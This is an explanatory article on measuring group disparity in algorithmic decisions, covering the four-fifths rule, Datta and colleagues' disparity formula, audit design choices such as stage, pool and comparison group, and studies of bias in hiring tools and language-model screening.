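# Group disparity as a measure of disparate impact in algorithmic decisions

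## What group disparity is and where it comes from

Group disparity is the difference between one group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members to whom a decision system gives a favourable decision, and the selection rate of everyone else. For example, 400 women and 600 men apply for a job, and a screening program picks 120 of the women and 270 of the men for interview. The selection rate is 30% for women and 45% for men, so the group disparity is 15 percentage points. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the impact ratio, which is about 0.67 here because women were selected at two thirds the rate of men.

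In this example, women are the protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Men are the comparison group. The same calculation works for loans, university places or police visits, whether a clerk, a points table or a neural network makes the decision. The idea that such gaps matter even when nobody meant to discriminate comes from American employment law of the 1970s. Computer scientists working on fair algorithms later began comparing group rates too. In 2016, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University defined group disparity as a quantity that a report on an automated system could include.

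### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

In the 1950s, Duke Power kept Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina in a single department, Labor, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955, the company began to require a high school diploma for work in the other departments. On July 2, 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, it added two general aptitude tests. Neither requirement mentioned race. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had diplomas, compared with 18% of Black men, and a 1966 federal decision on aptitude tests reported pass rates of 58% for white people and 6% for Black people. The gaps are 16 and 52 percentage points, though these figures are not selection rates at the plant.

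The appeals court found no discriminatory intent behind the tests and let them stand. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* on March 8, 1971. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, which Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* reproduces, extends the Act to practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". Burger wrote that the standard is business necessity: an employer may not use a practice that excludes Black applicants unless it can show that the practice is related to job performance. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face but not sufficiently justified. Burger also wrote that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

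The opinion sets no threshold for how far apart two groups' results must be before an employer has to justify a test, and officials needed one to decide which employers to pursue. The 80% figure came from a committee of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971, and the state published it in its guidelines the following year. Federal agencies were then working from two conflicting sets of guidance. In August 1978, four of them (the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Justice and Labor) adopted the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to give the government one position.

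The four-fifths rule is one sentence in paragraph 4D of those guidelines. Under this rule, the agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). Adverse impact is the guidelines' term for a substantially different selection rate that works against a race, sex or ethnic group. In the running example, men have the highest rate, 45%, and four-fifths of that is 36%. The program would have had to pick 144 women to reach 36%, but it picked 120.

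The word "generally" matters in that sentence because most of the rest of the paragraph lists exceptions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in candidates from one group who are unlike that group's usual applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from the same procedure's use elsewhere. So even in 1978 the 0.8 threshold was a way of deciding which cases to examine more closely, and people who quote it as a pass mark leave out most of the text. Its official standing is also in doubt. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines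 are unlawful, and OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed them from its hiring regulations. By October, the EEOC had sent the White House its own proposal to rescind them, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

### The formula

In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, took up a comparison that other computer scientists were already using. Many earlier approaches to fair classification, they note, had focused on group parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions for every group. Their own main interest was a method for measuring how much each input to a system (age, income, postcode) affects what the system does. They called it Quantitative Input Influence, or QII: the change in some chosen quantity when random draws from the population replace one or more of the inputs. Such a method needs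 a quantity to watch. For discrimination between groups they chose this one:

$$\left|\,P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{in group}) - P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{not in group})\,\right|$$

$P$ stands for probability, and the upright bar inside each bracket means "given that". The first term is the probability of a favourable decision given that a person belongs to the protected group, and the second is the same probability given that the person does not. The long outer bars take the absolute value, which removes any minus sign. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Datta and colleagues estimate them by counting cases in a dataset. For the job applicants, this gives |120/400 − 270/600| = |0.30 − 0.45| = 0.15.

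The paper's own notation looks more forbidding:

$$\left|\,E(c(\cdot)=1 \mid X\in\mathcal{Y}) - E(c(\cdot)=1 \mid X\notin\mathcal{Y})\,\right|$$

Here $c$ is the classifier, the program that sorts people into 1 (yes) and 0 (no). $X$ is a person's record, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of records that belong to the protected group. $E$ is an average, which for ones and zeros is the share of ones. The dot is a placeholder for the records given to the classifier. The formula gives the system's actual group disparity when those are people's real records, and the disparity it would have had when they are altered. QII is the difference between the two.

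Group disparity is an absolute value, so a figure of 15 points does not show which group is worse off. A program that picked 45% of women and 30% of men would have the same disparity. The signed difference, −15 points for women in the running example, shows the direction. The absolute value is also the same whether one counts selections or rejections. In the example, 70% of the women and 55% of the men did not get an interview, which is again a difference of 15 points. This is convenient in a case like policing, where a "1" from the classifier is bad for the person concerned.

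The formula also does not include how the system reached its decisions. It has no term for applicants' qualifications or for whether the program had access to their sex. Whoever calculates the disparity must know each person's sex, but the program can make its decisions without that information.

Datta and colleagues start with the ratio. Their introduction gives it as an example of a quantity worth measuring because American law uses it as evidence of disparate impact, and their section on group disparity opens with the 80% rule. They then switch to the difference because the ratio is unstable when the rate of positive decisions is low. They give no example, but suppose a much stricter program invites 1 of the 400 women and 3 of the 600 men. The rates are 0.25% and 0.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.5, well below four-fifths. If the program invites one more woman, the ratio rises to 1, while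 the difference falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, from 0.25 to zero. In the original example, inviting one more woman also changes the difference by a quarter of a point, but the ratio rises only from 0.667 to 0.672.

Their formula also departs from the guidelines by comparing the protected group with everybody else, whereas the four-fifths rule uses the group with the highest rate as its comparison. The two comparisons are the same when the data include only women and men, but they usually differ when there are five ethnic groups.

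The names are easy to confuse. One table in the 2016 paper reports a measure labelled "disp", which the caption calls group disparity and the text introducing the table calls the disparate impact ratio. For a classifier that predicts income from census data, the value is 0.286 with gender as an input and 0.295 without. If the measure is a difference, 0.29 means that the two sexes' rates of favourable results are 29 percentage points apart, but if it is a ratio, one sex gets the favourable result less than a third as often as the other. Those could be very different systems, and it is unclear from the labels which one the paper describes. A published figure should always come with its formula, or at least with the two selection rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

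### Reports for operators and overseers

Datta and colleagues wanted such figures for transparency reports, which describe to the public or an oversight body how a decision system treats individuals or groups. They imagine a police force that uses software to predict who will commit crimes and sends officers to visit the people ranked highest. A person who is visited will want to know which facts about them led to their high ranking. An oversight agency or the public will want to know whether the software treats races or age groups differently across the whole population. Group disparity helps answer this second question but is of little use to the person visited.

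The police force might test the software early for racial discrimination and publish a report voluntarily, or the agency might write one later, when it suspects harm. In both cases the paper assumes that the auditor knows the data on which the system operates and has what software testers call black-box access, which means complete control over the system's inputs and a full view of its outputs. In the job applicant example, the auditor has the records of all 1,000 people and can run any application, real or invented, through the program and see the decision. The auditor doesn't need to see the code, as Datta stressed in the university's announcement of the work, *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016).

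That announcement instead describes the necessary data as the data that trained the system. The difference matters for group disparity because rates in the training data show how the program would treat past applicants, who may have applied years earlier for other jobs, rather than how it treated the 1,000 applicants.

Anyone with a list of the decisions and each applicant's sex can calculate the gap without running the program. An auditor who wants to know which inputs produce the gap needs control over the inputs, because finding out means running the program again on altered records. Outsiders seldom have this control. Datta and colleagues contrast their setting with experiments on web services such as targeted advertising, where researchers work through a public interface, control some of the inputs, see some of the outputs and know little or nothing about the population. Their method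 suits cases where the operator cooperates or an overseer can require access.

In 2016 all of this was a proposal. The researchers trained their own classifiers, one to predict income from US census data and one to predict arrests from a long-running survey of young Americans, and called both applications hypothetical. Datta said at the time that some companies were beginning to issue transparency reports, but little work existed on how to compute their contents. The team was still looking for industrial partners who would let it try the method on systems in use.

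### A gap, a violation and an unfair system

People who argue about a figure like the 15-point gap often argue about different things. The gap itself is arithmetic, so two auditors who apply the same formula to the same 1,000 records will get the same number, whatever they think of the employer.

Whether the employer has broken the law depends on facts that the formula leaves out. Datta and colleagues give the example of a moving company whose hiring program receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with being hired. They note that the company could plead business necessity if the program bases its decisions on lifting ability, so it matters a great deal which of the two the program uses. An insurance office that gave the same lifting test to applicants for desk jobs might have exactly the same gap, but would have a hard time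 justifying it.

The 1978 guidelines work in the same way. According to the EEOC, the agencies consider a procedure with adverse impact discriminatory unless the employer has validated it with evidence that it predicts or measures job performance, or has met certain alternative conditions. Selection rates can therefore prompt an inquiry, which the employer's evidence can end, but they do not show whether a procedure measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, applies the same test to software that scores résumés. Burrows writes that the question for any screening device is whether it actually measures what the job requires.

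A system can be unfair even if its group disparity is zero. The screening program picked 390 of 1,000 people. A lottery that gave interviews to 39% of the women and 39% of the men would have no group disparity, but the best-qualified applicants who lost would still have a complaint. Many people also accept some gaps. Datta and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where most people accept standardised test scores even though the scores may stand in for several protected characteristics. Several universities had just dropped the tests for that reason. They could have agreed on all the figures with the universities that kept the tests and still disagreed about whether to use them.

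The authors take no side in such disputes. They call QII a "diagnostic tool" and say it implies no normative definition of fairness. It can show how much test scores influence admissions, but somebody else has to decide whether that influence is acceptable. This position seems right, but they do not quite keep to it. They introduce disparate impact as a measure of unfairness, and when they find that randomising most of the inputs to their income classifier would shrink the gap between the sexes, they write that a classifier without those inputs "would be fairer". That follows only if fairness means equal selection rates.

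## Choosing the decision, the groups and the pool of people

The 15-point gap between women and men in the running example depends on the choices to count interviews rather than job offers, include everyone who applied, compare women with men, and treat all 1,000 applications as one competition. Changing any of them can shrink, widen or reverse the gap, even with the same program and applicants. An auditor should therefore make and record these choices before looking at the results.

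### The stage at which to measure

Most selection happens in steps, and the gap at one step can run in the opposite direction from the gap at the end. In December 1978, a Connecticut state agency gave a written test to employees who wanted permanent posts as welfare supervisors. According to a transcript of the later argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, 26 of the 48 Black candidates (54%) and 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%) passed, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then chose 46 people from those who had passed. It considered their work records and supervisors' recommendations and, as the appeals court described it, applied an affirmative-action program. It promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%), so the impact ratio for the whole process was 1.70.

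The impact ratio for a multi-stage process is the product of the ratios at each stage. Among those who had passed the test, the state promoted 42% of the Black candidates and 17% of the white ones, a ratio of 2.49. Multiplying this by the test's ratio of 0.68 gives 1.70 for the whole process. A stage that favours a group can cancel one that disadvantages it, and the overall ratio then shows neither effect.

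Four Black employees who had failed the test sued, and the state answered that its "bottom line", the overall promotion results, favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court rejected that defence by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982; text on FindLaw). Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the law protects each employee's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black employees did not make up for an unjustified test. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that because the four had used group figures to make their case, the state could use them in its defence. Powell has a point about consistency, but stage-by-stage figures are more useful for measurement because they also let us calculate the bottom line, which doesn't show the results at each stage.

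The U.S. Department of Labor's *Employment Activity Data Requirements* took the same approach in its instructions to officials who audited federal contractors. In its example, applicants need a high school diploma to take a test and must pass the test to get an interview. The official had to check for adverse impact at each of these steps.

### Who belongs in the pool

The pool is the set of people whose outcomes an auditor counts. Suppose the job in the running example requires a forklift certificate, which 100 of the 400 women and 60 of the 600 men lack. The program rejected all 160 of them. If the auditor leaves them out, the selection rates are 40% for women (120 of 300) and 50% for men (270 of 540). The same program now has a gap of 10 points instead of 15, and its impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.8, which meets the four-fifths threshold.

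Leaving these people out makes sense if the question is how the program treats applicants who meet the requirement. But it leaves the requirement itself unexamined, and 75% of the women meet it compared with 90% of the men. The auditor can report the requirement as a separate stage with an impact ratio of 0.83. Multiplying this by the ratio of 0.8 among those who meet the requirement gives the original 0.67. For online applications, the U.S. Department of Labor had its officials obtain the basic criteria that the employer used to decide who counted as an applicant. Without such a record, an employer could choose the criteria afterwards to get a smaller gap.

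Applicant data leaves out people who never applied, whether or not the auditor counts unqualified applicants. If a job advertisement discourages women from applying, the women who still apply may be unusually well qualified, and their selection rate may look acceptable. The diploma figures in *Griggs* avoided this problem because they covered men across North Carolina, but they also included many men who would never have wanted a job at the plant.

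### Everybody else or the most selected group

With more than two groups, Datta and colleagues' formula and the four-fifths rule no longer use the same comparison group. The example below shows how much this matters, using the same 1,000 applicants divided by ethnic group instead of sex and a hypothetical split of the program's 390 selections. The differences are signed, in percentage points.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Difference from everybody else | Difference from highest group | Impact ratio to highest group |
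|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 of 500 | 40.0% | +2.0 | −15.0 | 0.73 |
| Black | 60 of 200 | 30.0% | −11.3 | −25.0 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 75 of 200 | 37.5% | −1.9 | −17.5 | 0.68 |
| Asian | 55 of 100 | 55.0% | +17.8 | 0 | 1.00 |

Black applicants are 11 points behind everybody else and 25 points behind Asian applicants. White applicants do slightly better than everybody else, yet their ratio of 0.73 would count as a sign of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

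The rate for "everybody else" is an average that depends most on the large groups. It also includes any other group that fares badly, which lowers the average and makes the gap look smaller. Comparing with the group that has the highest rate avoids that, but that group may be tiny. If eight people from a fifth group had applied and the program had picked six of them, their 75% would have become the standard for the other 1,000 applicants. The first comparison measures how a group does against everyone else, and the second measures how far it is from the best rate any group got, so neither is the correct one in general. A reader who has the counts for every group can calculate both.

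### Groups within groups

An auditor who checks sex and then race can miss a gap that affects people of one sex and one race. Take another program with 1,000 applicants:

| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 of 100 (20%) | 140 of 300 (47%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Men | 80 of 150 (53%) | 160 of 450 (36%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Both | 100 of 250 (40%) | 300 of 750 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

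Women and men have the same selection rate, as do Black and white applicants, so both group disparities are zero. But the program selected only 20% of Black women, compared with 42% of everyone else. White women's higher rate hides this in the figures for women, and Black men's higher rate hides it in the figures for Black applicants. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives a similar toy example. The gaps cancel exactly only with contrived numbers, but they can cancel in part whenever Black men are selected at a higher rate than Black women.

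Gaps between combined groups are harder to measure reliably because the groups are smaller. Two sexes and four ethnic groups make eight combinations, some of which may have so few applicants that chance alone can produce large gaps.

### Pooling across jobs: the pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, May 2026) is the largest study of these choices in real decisions. It covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022, and supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to veto the findings.

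Applicants to these jobs play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as the company does in its publications. Some clients see finer categories, such as "highly recommend". If a client interviews only people in the top category, the gap between groups that matters to its applicants could be quite different.

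With all applications in one pool, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The gap between Black and white applicants is 5.8 percentage points, and the impact ratio is about 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics found a similar result in an earlier analysis of pooled data.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016) supports this choice, since it calls for employers to keep information on adverse impact "for each job". The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's recommendation rate was below four-fifths of the rate for the position's most selected racial group and the difference was statistically significant (a z-score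 of at least 1.96 in a test comparing two proportions). They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race.

Running this many tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Before the correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. After it, 82 did, or 10.62% of the 772 positions with enough data for this comparison. The corrected share was 5.32% for Asian applicants and below 0.5% for white applicants. The researchers treat the corrected figures as their main result but note that the uncorrected ones may matter as much in enforcement, because an agency can choose which employers to investigate.

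The flagged positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, rounds the first figure to 26% and gives it as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of their applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

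Part of the reason that pooling hides all this is dilution, since most positions were not flagged. Stanford HAI offers another explanation: a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs may look fair on average. Pooling can hide a gap even when Black applicants do worse in both jobs, as in these invented figures:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
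|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants' recommendation rate is 20 points lower in each job but equal overall, because three quarters of them applied for the job with the higher recommendation rates. If a vendor published only the last row, its arithmetic would be correct, but it would be pooling finance and warehouse applicants, who were not competing with each other. New York City's official example for bias audits nevertheless appears to merge data across positions and employers, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

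The pymetrics data also show how much results can change when groups combine race and sex. The models recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men, and only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women. For Black women as a separate group, the figure was 43.84%, much higher than the 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole. Some of that increase may come from the change of comparison group. Dividing each race by sex can raise the highest group rate but cannot lower it, because a race's rate is an average of the rates for its women and men. The figure for Black men also rose, to 35.43%, and the pooled recommendation rate was slightly higher for Black women (53.0%) than for Black men (52.0%). The researchers conclude that the combined groups show much the same disparities as race does alone. The data are therefore strong evidence that testing for sex alone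 misses adverse impact against Black women, but only weak evidence that Black women fare worse than Black men.

Selection rates for each position count applications rather than people, so they also don't show how many people are recommended for none of the positions they apply to. The vendor stores game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, so a person who applies to several employers is often judged on the same results. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent.

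The study has several limits. About 60% of applicants had no race on record. The researchers expect this to make them undercount the affected applications, which is reasonable for the totals, but the rates could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The study also measured recommendations rather than hires, and the researchers do not know how employers used the recommendations, although they think employers were very likely to reject anyone without one. The data end in 2022, come from a single vendor that uses games instead of résumés, and include applicants from many countries, to whom the researchers applied an American standard. The researchers could not measure how well anyone would have done the job. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial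 disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Pymetrics says it tries to remove disparities from each model before use, and outside researchers confirmed this for the seven models they inspected in a study that the company funded. These checks do not justify relying on the pooled figure. The gaps may have appeared because the actual applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the models, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed the models.

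### When a split explains a gap

Splitting the pool can also make a gap disappear. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the running example were applying to two departments:

| Department | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60 of 100 (60%) | 225 of 375 (60%) |
| Customer support | 60 of 300 (20%) | 45 of 225 (20%) |
| Both | 120 of 400 (30%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |

Within each department, women and men have the same selection rate. The whole 15-point gap exists because most women applied to the department that rejected most of its applicants.

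Something similar happened at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university received 8,442 graduate applications from men and 4,321 from women, and admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) recounts these figures from the original analysis by Peter Bickel and colleagues. Each department made its own admissions decisions, however, and women had the higher admission rate in all but two of the departments that *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* shows. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

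Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a gap vanishes or reverses like this after the data is split. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) illustrates a full reversal with 26 applicants. The history department admits 1 of 5 men and 2 of 8 women, and geography admits 6 of 8 men and 4 of 5 women. Each department admits a higher share of women than men, but together they admit 7 of the 13 men and 6 of the 13 women.

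Researchers have turned the comparison within departments into a fairness condition of its own. Conditional statistical parity, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines it, requires equal selection rates among people who are alike on certain "legitimate" factors, meaning factors that ethics or law can justify. If $D$ is the department, the condition is that for every department $d$:

$$P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{in group}, D=d) = P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{not in group}, D=d)$$

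The formula can be applied to any factor, even one that nobody could justify, so someone has to argue for the choice of $D$. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) applies the condition to Berkeley and treats it as a possible justification for the overall gap. *Fair Enough?* (2023) goes further and concludes that the admissions committees did not directly discriminate, but leaves open whether a gap that arises through choice of department is fair. The conclusion about direct discrimination seems too strong, because equal admission rates in a department would also result if the women who applied were better qualified than the men and the committee marked them down.

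Bickel and colleagues wrote that women's "socialisation and education" had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes this passage because accounts of the paradox often leave it out. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that a department might also have advertised its programme in a way that discouraged women. Admission rates would not reveal this, because they cover only the people who applied.

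A split by department therefore explains a gap if the departments decide separately and the applicants chose freely between them. If the organisation being audited sorted people into the departments, the split hides the effect of that sorting. At Duke Power before 1965, comparing Black and white workers' pay within each department would have shown no gap, because all the Black workers were in Labor, with nobody to compare them with. Splitting by the result of a disputed test has the same flaw. In *Teal*, comparing only the people who had passed would have removed the test's effect from the figures.

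In the running example, an auditor would ask whether the employer had steered women towards customer support, and why that department was so much harder to get into. If it was harder only because it had few vacancies, the screening program probably did not cause the gap. If the employer had set a stricter cut-off there without a job-related reason, women would have a complaint even though the rates in each row are equal. In either case, the auditor should report both the overall gap and the split by department.

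### Tests that change only the name

Another way to look for discrimination is to send the system pairs of invented applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name. Economists first did this with human recruiters. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than equivalent résumés with Black-sounding names. Two studies from 2024, described in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), found race and gender disparities in screening by language models too.

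More recent results are different. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States. They built four pairs of candidates for each posting, or 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers showed each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen.

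The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies shape models' behaviour after initial training reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the newest OpenAI models, whereas an employer might leave it on.

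Their averages pool thousands of jobs, so they can hide effects, as the pymetrics averages can. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest race gap, the two candidates in a pair got different answers in 3,643 cases, about 15% of the total. The net gap was only 3 points because many of these differences cancelled out. Some of them may have had nothing to do with race, since any two names can affect a model's answer differently, but one candidate in each of these pairs would still have lost a phone screen.

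A name test measures the effect of one signal when everything else is equal, whereas group disparity measures how outcomes differ between real groups of people, who usually differ in other ways too. The pymetrics models score gameplay, so changing an applicant's name would presumably change nothing, but 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The two measures can also give opposite results. A language model that slightly favours women's names could still select fewer women if it also marks down career breaks and more women have them.

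In the running example, suppose an auditor puts men's names on the 400 women's applications and the program now selects 124 of them instead of 120. The name then accounts for 1 point of the 15-point gap. The other 14 come from differences elsewhere in the applications, which might be relevant skills or hints of the applicant's sex that the auditor did not change. Such hints can survive even careful editing. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested 620 résumés on nine language models and found that demographic information could still be recovered from the prose at an overall rate of 0.757 after controlling for the fields that employers can easily remove. A name test that finds no effect is therefore good evidence that names don't affect selection, but much weaker evidence that sex or race doesn't.

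## Calculating the difference, the ratio and measures for scores

Once an auditor has chosen the decision, the two groups and the pool, they need only four counts to calculate the disparity: the number of people the system selected and the number it rejected in each group.

| | Selected | Rejected | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 120 | 280 | 400 | 30% |
| Men | 270 | 330 | 600 | 45% |
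| Both | 390 | 610 | 1,000 | 39% |

These rates give a signed difference of −15 points (30 − 45), a group disparity of 15 points and an impact ratio of 0.67 (30/45). It is safer to leave rounding until last, because a ratio of 0.796 rounds to 0.80 and then appears to meet the four-fifths threshold.

The gap can also be expressed as a number of people, calculated in one of two ways. If the program had selected women at the men's rate, 180 women would have been given interviews, 60 more than were. If the employer can hold only 390 interviews, equal rates mean selecting 39% of each sex, or 156 women and 234 men, so 36 more women and 36 fewer men would get an interview. An auditor who reports how many people a gap affected should say which calculation they used.

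### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

The difference and the ratio can rank the same programs differently. In this table, the protected group's selection rate comes first in each pair.

| Selection rates | Difference | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 30% and 45% | 15 points | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.52 |
| 75% and 90% | 15 points | 0.83 | 2.50 | 0.33 |

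If the selection rate is 1% for the protected group and 2% for the comparison group, the difference is only one percentage point, but members of the protected group are half as likely to be selected. Rates of 30% and 45% differ by 15 percentage points, as do rates of 75% and 90%, but only the first pair has a ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. If a program selects 75% of the protected group and 90% of other people, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.83, which meets the four-fifths threshold. But the program rejects members of the protected group 2.5 times as often as other people (25% against 10%). The difference is 15 percentage points either way. If the selection rates are 1% and 2%, the program selects members of the protected group half as often, but the rejection rates are 99% and 98%, so counting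 rejections makes the gap look small.

Researchers often choose between the two measures out of habit. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, talked to five teams that had used one of them in training a model. All five had used the difference, simply because earlier papers did. Yeh and colleagues prefer the ratio, and their main argument comes from a short identity:

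$$1 - \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{difference}}{\text{larger rate}}$$

In the running example, both sides equal one third. The larger rate cannot exceed 1, so the left side is always at least as large as the difference. If the ratio is 0.8 or more, the difference is therefore at most 20 percentage points, but the ratio can be low even when the difference is small.

Yeh and colleagues also drew 1.5 million simple models at random and compared the models' error rates between groups, using one dataset on reoffending and another on political lies. When the models had no access to race or party, or to features that stood in for them, the differences in false positive and false negative rates stayed small, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. In such a case, a developer's commitment to a small difference may mean very little. They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to use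 the difference, and they advise anyone who uses the difference to report the ratio as well.

Datta and colleagues chose the difference because the ratio is unstable at low rates, whereas Yeh and colleagues worry that the difference can miss a real doubling of risk. They disagree less than it seems, because the instability comes from small numbers of selections. If a program selects 4,000 of 400,000 women and 12,000 of 600,000 men, the rates are 1% and 2%, but the ratio of 0.5 is stable. Yeh and colleagues leave open which measure is less sensitive to noise. Their case for the ratio is also weaker when it isn't obvious whether to count selections or rejections, since the identity holds for both but the two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions.

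The choice of measure should depend on the question. The difference suits questions about how many people a gap affects. With a gap of 15 percentage points, 15 of every 100 women missed an interview they would have had at the men's rate. The ratio of selection rates suits scarce opportunities, where most people fail and a member of one group wants to know how much worse their chances are. When nearly everyone passes and the harm comes from being refused, as with opening a bank account, the ratio of rejection rates is more informative.

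The odds ratio carries the same information whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. A group's odds of selection are the number selected divided by the number rejected, which is 120/280 or 0.43 for women and 270/330 or 0.82 for men. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives 0.52, and counting rejections instead gives the reciprocal, 1.91. The pair 75% and 90% is the most unequal of the three by odds ratio, although its impact ratio is the mildest. The drawback of the odds ratio is that people misread it as a ratio of chances. That pair has an odds ratio of 0.33, but the protected group's chance of selection is 83% of the other group's, not a third.

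### Summaries for several groups

Two groups have one gap between them, but four groups have six. The hypothetical split by ethnic group in the previous section had selection rates of 40% for white applicants, 30% for Black applicants, 37.5% for Hispanic applicants and 55% for Asian applicants. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
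| Black | | 7.5 | 25.0 |
| Hispanic | | | 17.5 |

The largest gap is 25 points, and the average of the six gaps is 12.9 points. Averaging each group's distance from the overall rate of 39%, weighted by group size, gives 4.2 points. All three figures are correct summaries of the same 1,000 decisions, so the statement "the disparity is 4 points" means little if the measure isn't named.

Listing every pair of groups shows all the gaps, but the list soon gets long. Eight combinations of sex and ethnic group make 28 pairs, and a reader can pick whichever one suits an argument. The list also leaves out how many people are in each group.

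The largest gap depends only on the best and worst rates. It would still be 25 points if white and Hispanic applicants also had a rate of 30%, even though 900 of the 1,000 applicants would then be 25 points behind Asian applicants. Ignoring the groups in between matters less when only one group is badly off. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) tested measures of bias on systems that verify identity from physical traits, such as faces. When one group had more errors and the rest were alike, measures that use only the extremes ranked every system correctly, because no group fell in between.

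Chance also inflates such summaries. Even if a program treats eight groups identically, their measured rates will differ a little, and the largest gap will be between the groups that happen to have the highest and lowest rates. In simulations for *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), all the summaries tested overestimated how much a model's performance varied between groups.

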